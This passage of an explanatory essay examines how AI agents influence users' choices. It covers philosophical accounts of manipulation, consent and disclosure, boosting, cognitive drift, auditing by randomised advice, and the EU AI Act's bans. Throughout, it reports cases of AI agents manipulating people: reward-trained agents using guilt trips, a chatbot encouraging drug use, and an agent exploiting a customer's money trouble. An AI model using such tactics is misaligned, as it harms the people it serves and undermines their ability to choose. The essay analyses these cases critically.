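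But unavoidable influence differs from influence that someone has optimised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. If the purchasing manager's agent listed five suppliers in random order, each would come first about a fifth of the time, whereas an agent that has learned which order gets results can put the same supplier first every time.

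Defenders can reply that Jones harmed his rival, whereas a nudge is supposed to help. Refusing to optimise also has a drawback, since people in the basket game scored higher when a model had picked some of the visible cells to help them. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the designer's purpose, and the fact that influence is unavoidable then adds little support.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people can hardly refuse a nudge they haven't noticed. The manager can skip "call references" with a click, but she may not think to do so if she doesn't know that the agent arranged her list to get her to call. The agent could tell her, and there is some evidence that nudges work about as well when people know about them. If this one does, the agent gains nothing by keeping it secret, and if it works only when she doesn't know about it, that is a good reason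 not to use it.

The conclusion also assumes that the designer knows what serves people. If a default is worth 2 to each person it suits and −6 to each person it doesn't, it does more good than harm only if it suits more than three quarters of the people whose choice it changes. Defenders can reply that a default picked at random will be wrong for some people too. This reply is fair if the agent is working towards something the manager has said she wants. It is less convincing if the designer thinks she wants the wrong thing, or if the company that pays for the agent profits from her choice.

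### Deception, weakness and bypassed reason

Some accounts treat manipulation as a kind of deception. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a version in 1996 in which the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This includes getting her to pay too much attention to something unimportant, so a seller can manipulate a customer by showing her only a true but misleading number. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this view but calls it the most influential. Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for the account because they can work without misleading anyone.

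Joel Rudinow's 1978 account defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, which covers those cases. For example, a doctor might make clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might take it to stay on good terms with her. But many helpful things also work because people have weaknesses. A reminder works because people forget, so the account needs a way to separate exploiting a weakness from compensating for it.

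The remaining approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits many worries about software, but it leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

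The table applies the accounts to three cases. In the last one, the agent writes to the manager, "I've told everyone you'll make these calls today. I'd hate to let them down."

| | Does it deceive? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Does it bypass reason by being hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder the person asked for | No | No, it makes up for one at her request | No |
| A plate left within a partner's reach | No | No, taking the plate is a sensible move | Only if a hidden purpose is enough, since the partner can see the plate |
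| A task described so that refusal feels rude | Only if the agent is wrong about what others expect | Yes, her reluctance to seem rude | No, she can feel the pressure |

The reminder passes every test, but the message that makes refusal feel rude fails at least one. The plate is harder to classify because the partner could not know why the agent put it there. A designer could resolve this by having the agent explain its purpose beforehand.

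Michael Klenk gives another account, in which a manipulator influences people without regard to whether the method shows them good reasons. This fits trained agents uncomfortably well, since training favours any method that raises the reward, whether an honest argument or a guilt trip.

Good intentions alone don't make influence acceptable either. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably forgive the friend, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

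Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it often matters more to identify the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem, an approach designers can also use.

### Consent, disclosure and refusal

A person can consent to being influenced without consenting to the goal. The manager might be happy for the agent to reorder her list so that she remembers her reference calls, but not so that her department processes more orders per day. An agent should therefore ask about both the influence and its goal, and it should ask before it starts, because an agent that has already changed what she wants can get her consent too easily.

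Disclosure should cover the agent's purpose and where that purpose came from. The analysts who worked with Claude Code knew that it was an AI and could read its arguments, but they didn't know that someone had assigned its preferences. A useful notice would give specifics, such as "Delivery times come first because your company rewards quick orders." But disclosure isn't enough by itself. People followed a chatbot's investment advice just as much when they knew that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

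Refusing should be easy, and the agent should accept a refusal instead of treating it as a delay. When an agent influences people through its actions, they need an equivalent of saying no, such as a button that tells the agent to stop steering them.

It also matters whether the influence is on or off by default. The European Commission has proposed letting consumers switch off addictive features in apps. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of the European Parliament who object that this leaves users to turn the features off themselves, even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. The Socialists and Democrats group wants such features off until the user explicitly agrees to them. Since many people never change the default, it could affect more users than the option to switch the features off.

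Limits on personal data are harder to design, because an agent needs information about people to help them. An agent that estimates how steeply a patient discounts the future can time its encouragement well, but a lender could use the same estimate to find people who will accept a ruinous loan. Designers can restrict each piece of data to specific purposes and delete signs of distress or money trouble that the task doesn't require. These limits won't stop an agent from inferring a weakness during a conversation, but they make it harder to build a profile of someone's weaknesses over months.

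Finally, the person should regularly review what the agent has been doing. The review should show her what she said she wanted at the start, what she does now, and which tactics the agent used in between, so that she can decide whether she has learned something or drifted. Asking only whether she is satisfied would miss a preference shift.

Some of these limits can be built into the reward function. In the first office example, when interrupting the manager reduced the reward by 1.5, the agent chose influence by action, worth 7.7, over a request worth 7.3. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.5 for any influence the agent hasn't disclosed. Influence by action is then worth 7.2 and the nudge 7.1, both less than the request's 7.3, so the agent asks her. But an agent will still use a hidden tactic if it works well enough to outweigh the penalty. If the manager has ruled out a tactic, the designer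 should remove it from the agent's options.

### Equipping people instead of steering them

Boosting means improving people's ability to make their own decisions. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted it with nudging in 2017. A nudge might put the best supplier at the top of the manager's list, while a boost would teach her a quick way to compare suppliers' total costs. She could use the method without the agent, check the agent's advice with it, or apply it to choices the agent's designer never thought of.

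Self-nudging is arranging one's own surroundings to influence one's own behavior. Someone who sets her phone to lock its apps at ten is nudging herself, and so is a manager who puts "call references" at the top of her own list. This avoids most objections to nudging, because the person picks the goal, knows about the nudge and can remove it.

Boosts take time and effort, so they suit skills that people use often. They also work only if people want to learn. When someone will make a choice only once, a good default may be kinder than teaching them how to choose.

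Boosting isn't free of influence either, since whoever chooses the lesson also chooses what to leave out. Tagliabue (2022), in *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting*, notes that neither nudging nor boosting is supposed to coerce people, but that most situations in which people choose involve some coercion anyway. A company could teach the manager to compare delivery times well without ever mentioning references. Much like boosting, an agent rewarded for a person's empowerment leaves the choice of goal to her, but it needn't teach her anything.

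### A proposal for resisting gradual drift

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes boosts for people who use AI over long periods. It defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a starting point to a state the person wouldn't normally have reached alone. Drift can be cognitive, affecting beliefs, confidence and what someone accepts as evidence, or behavioural, affecting actions such as how often they check an AI's answers or hand tasks over to it.

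They describe a feedback loop behind this. People ask questions that reflect what they already believe, and the chatbot adapts to them and tends to agree. Its fluent answers make them more confident even when they have learned nothing new, so they ask narrower questions and check less. The effects can also spread to people who don't use AI. If one member of a family starts making confident political claims without checking them, the others may come to expect less evidence.

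The proposal gives people simple rules for four moments.

| When | What to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plan to consult an independent source |
| During a conversation | An answer feels unusually persuasive, or confidence rises quickly | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style |
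| Over days or weeks | The same question keeps coming back in new words, or a weekly review is due | Ask for alternatives and reasons the framing could mislead, or take a break |
| Before acting | Checking seems unnecessary | Make an independent check that suits the stakes, and wait before a major decision |

People can also build the rules into the software, for example by instructing a chatbot to play devil's advocate. This self-nudge saves them from having to remember the rules every time.

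Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't always harmful, since learning also changes people gradually. They worry about change that nobody notices or manages. But some of the rules apply only when a person notices that something needs checking, and drift makes that harder to notice. The analysts who repeated their agent's arguments as their own might never have felt that anything needed checking. Rules with an outside trigger, such as a weekly review or a check before every large order, seem more dependable than rules that rely on a person's sense that something is wrong.

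The paper proposes the rules without testing them. Its research agenda calls for experiments over many sessions that measure whether people check more and judge their own confidence better, and whether the benefit fades. It also suggests testing changes to the way people work, such as having them write down their own view before the AI responds, which would create a record for later review.

### Auditing influence by randomising advice

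A person can't reliably tell from her own review how much an agent influences her, since she may accept its recommendations simply because they are good. Random recommendations can separate influence from agreement, as the coin flips did in the analysts' experiment.

Suppose two suppliers, A and B, are about equally good. The agent flips a coin to decide which to recommend, and its influence is

$$I = P(\text{she picks A} \mid \text{it recommends A}) - P(\text{she picks A} \mid \text{it recommends B})$$

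If she picks A 70% of the time when the agent recommends it and 45% of the time when the agent recommends B, the agent's influence is 25 percentage points. With 100 orders of each kind, the margin of error is about 13 points. With 20 of each kind, it is about 30 points, so an auditor would usually have to combine results from many users. Repeating the audit every few months would show whether people are becoming more dependent on the agent.

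The audit can also test whether the influence depends on secrecy. The agent could explain its goal for a random half of the orders. If its influence is 25 points without the explanation and 5 with it, most of the influence depended on her not knowing the goal. Even 400 orders would barely be enough to detect a gap of that size.

Randomising is fair to the manager only if the options are about equally good and she has agreed to the audit, though she needn't know which recommendations are random. Restricting the audit to close calls also limits what it can show, because a manager who accepts either option in a close call might still reject bad advice. An auditor could test that by planting known errors and correcting them before an order goes out.

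Randomising single recommendations also can't detect a change in what she wants. If months with the agent have made her care more about delivery times, that change affects her choices whichever supplier the agent recommends. Detecting it would take a long trial with randomly assigned agents. Outside researchers can seldom run such a trial without a company's help, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that the law should give them independent ways to audit AI systems and get data.

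### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
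- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define a material distortion as a substantial effect on behaviour, beyond minor influence or lawful persuasion. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually wouldn't count.

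Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as when a system learns manipulative techniques because they earn good human feedback during training. One of the guidelines' examples is a well-being chatbot that its provider meant to keep users healthy, but that exploits their vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise dangerously hard. The ban doesn't apply if manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

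Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the AI materially distorts a person's behavior and is likely to cause significant harm, but a regulator needn't show that it impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting it may violate Article 5(1)(a).

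Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the bans as high and partly subjective. An AI that appeals to emotions, for instance, remains legal if it is open about what it does and gives accurate information. The guidelines also say authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines aren't binding and each case needs its own assessment.

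### The law in late 2026

The AI Act's manipulation bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these bans. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the law also added two bans, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither new ban concerns influence over a user's choices.

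According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the act for AI systems from companies that also provide the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce it for most other systems.

Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This is a much weaker disclosure than stating the agent's purpose, and the analysts would have learned nothing new from it.

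On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the act would ban manipulative sales tactics, such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, and give people clear rights when an AI agent buys things for them. It would also add safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

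### Which agents the ban would reach

Few of the agents that researchers have built or simulated would clearly fall under Article 5, even if a company released them.

| Agent | Main difficulty in applying the ban | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users | Users already wanted encouragement, so a regulator would have to show that it changed their decisions | Probably |
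| Customer-service agent that used money trouble to sell a $150 voucher in place of a $420 refund | Losing $270 may not be significant harm, and being short of money may not be a specific economic situation | Uncertain |
| Chatbot that covertly argued about politics for eight weeks | It hardly changed people's views | Probably not |
| Coding agent with a randomly assigned preference | It argued honestly, and both options were defensible | No |
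| Recommender that gives a viewer a taste for quiz shows | A changed taste isn't significant harm | No |
| Car that cuts in to slow drivers down | Drivers can see what it is doing | Probably not |

Some of these answers would change if the stakes were higher. If a company secretly instructed a coding agent to favour one method in a drug trial, and patients were seriously harmed as a result, hiding the instruction might count as a deceptive technique. A recommender could also violate the ban if it made people so dependent on it that their health suffered.

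Other laws have lower thresholds. Under EU consumer law, a regulator only needs to show that an unfair practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, so that law may work better against the customer-service agent. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data-protection authorities treat some nudges that lead people to give up personal data as unfair.

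These laws give less protection to someone like the purchasing manager. She isn't a consumer when she buys for her employer, and an agent that gradually makes her care less about references is unlikely to do her significant harm. Her employer and the agent's designer will mostly determine whether she can see its purpose, refuse its influence or review its effects.
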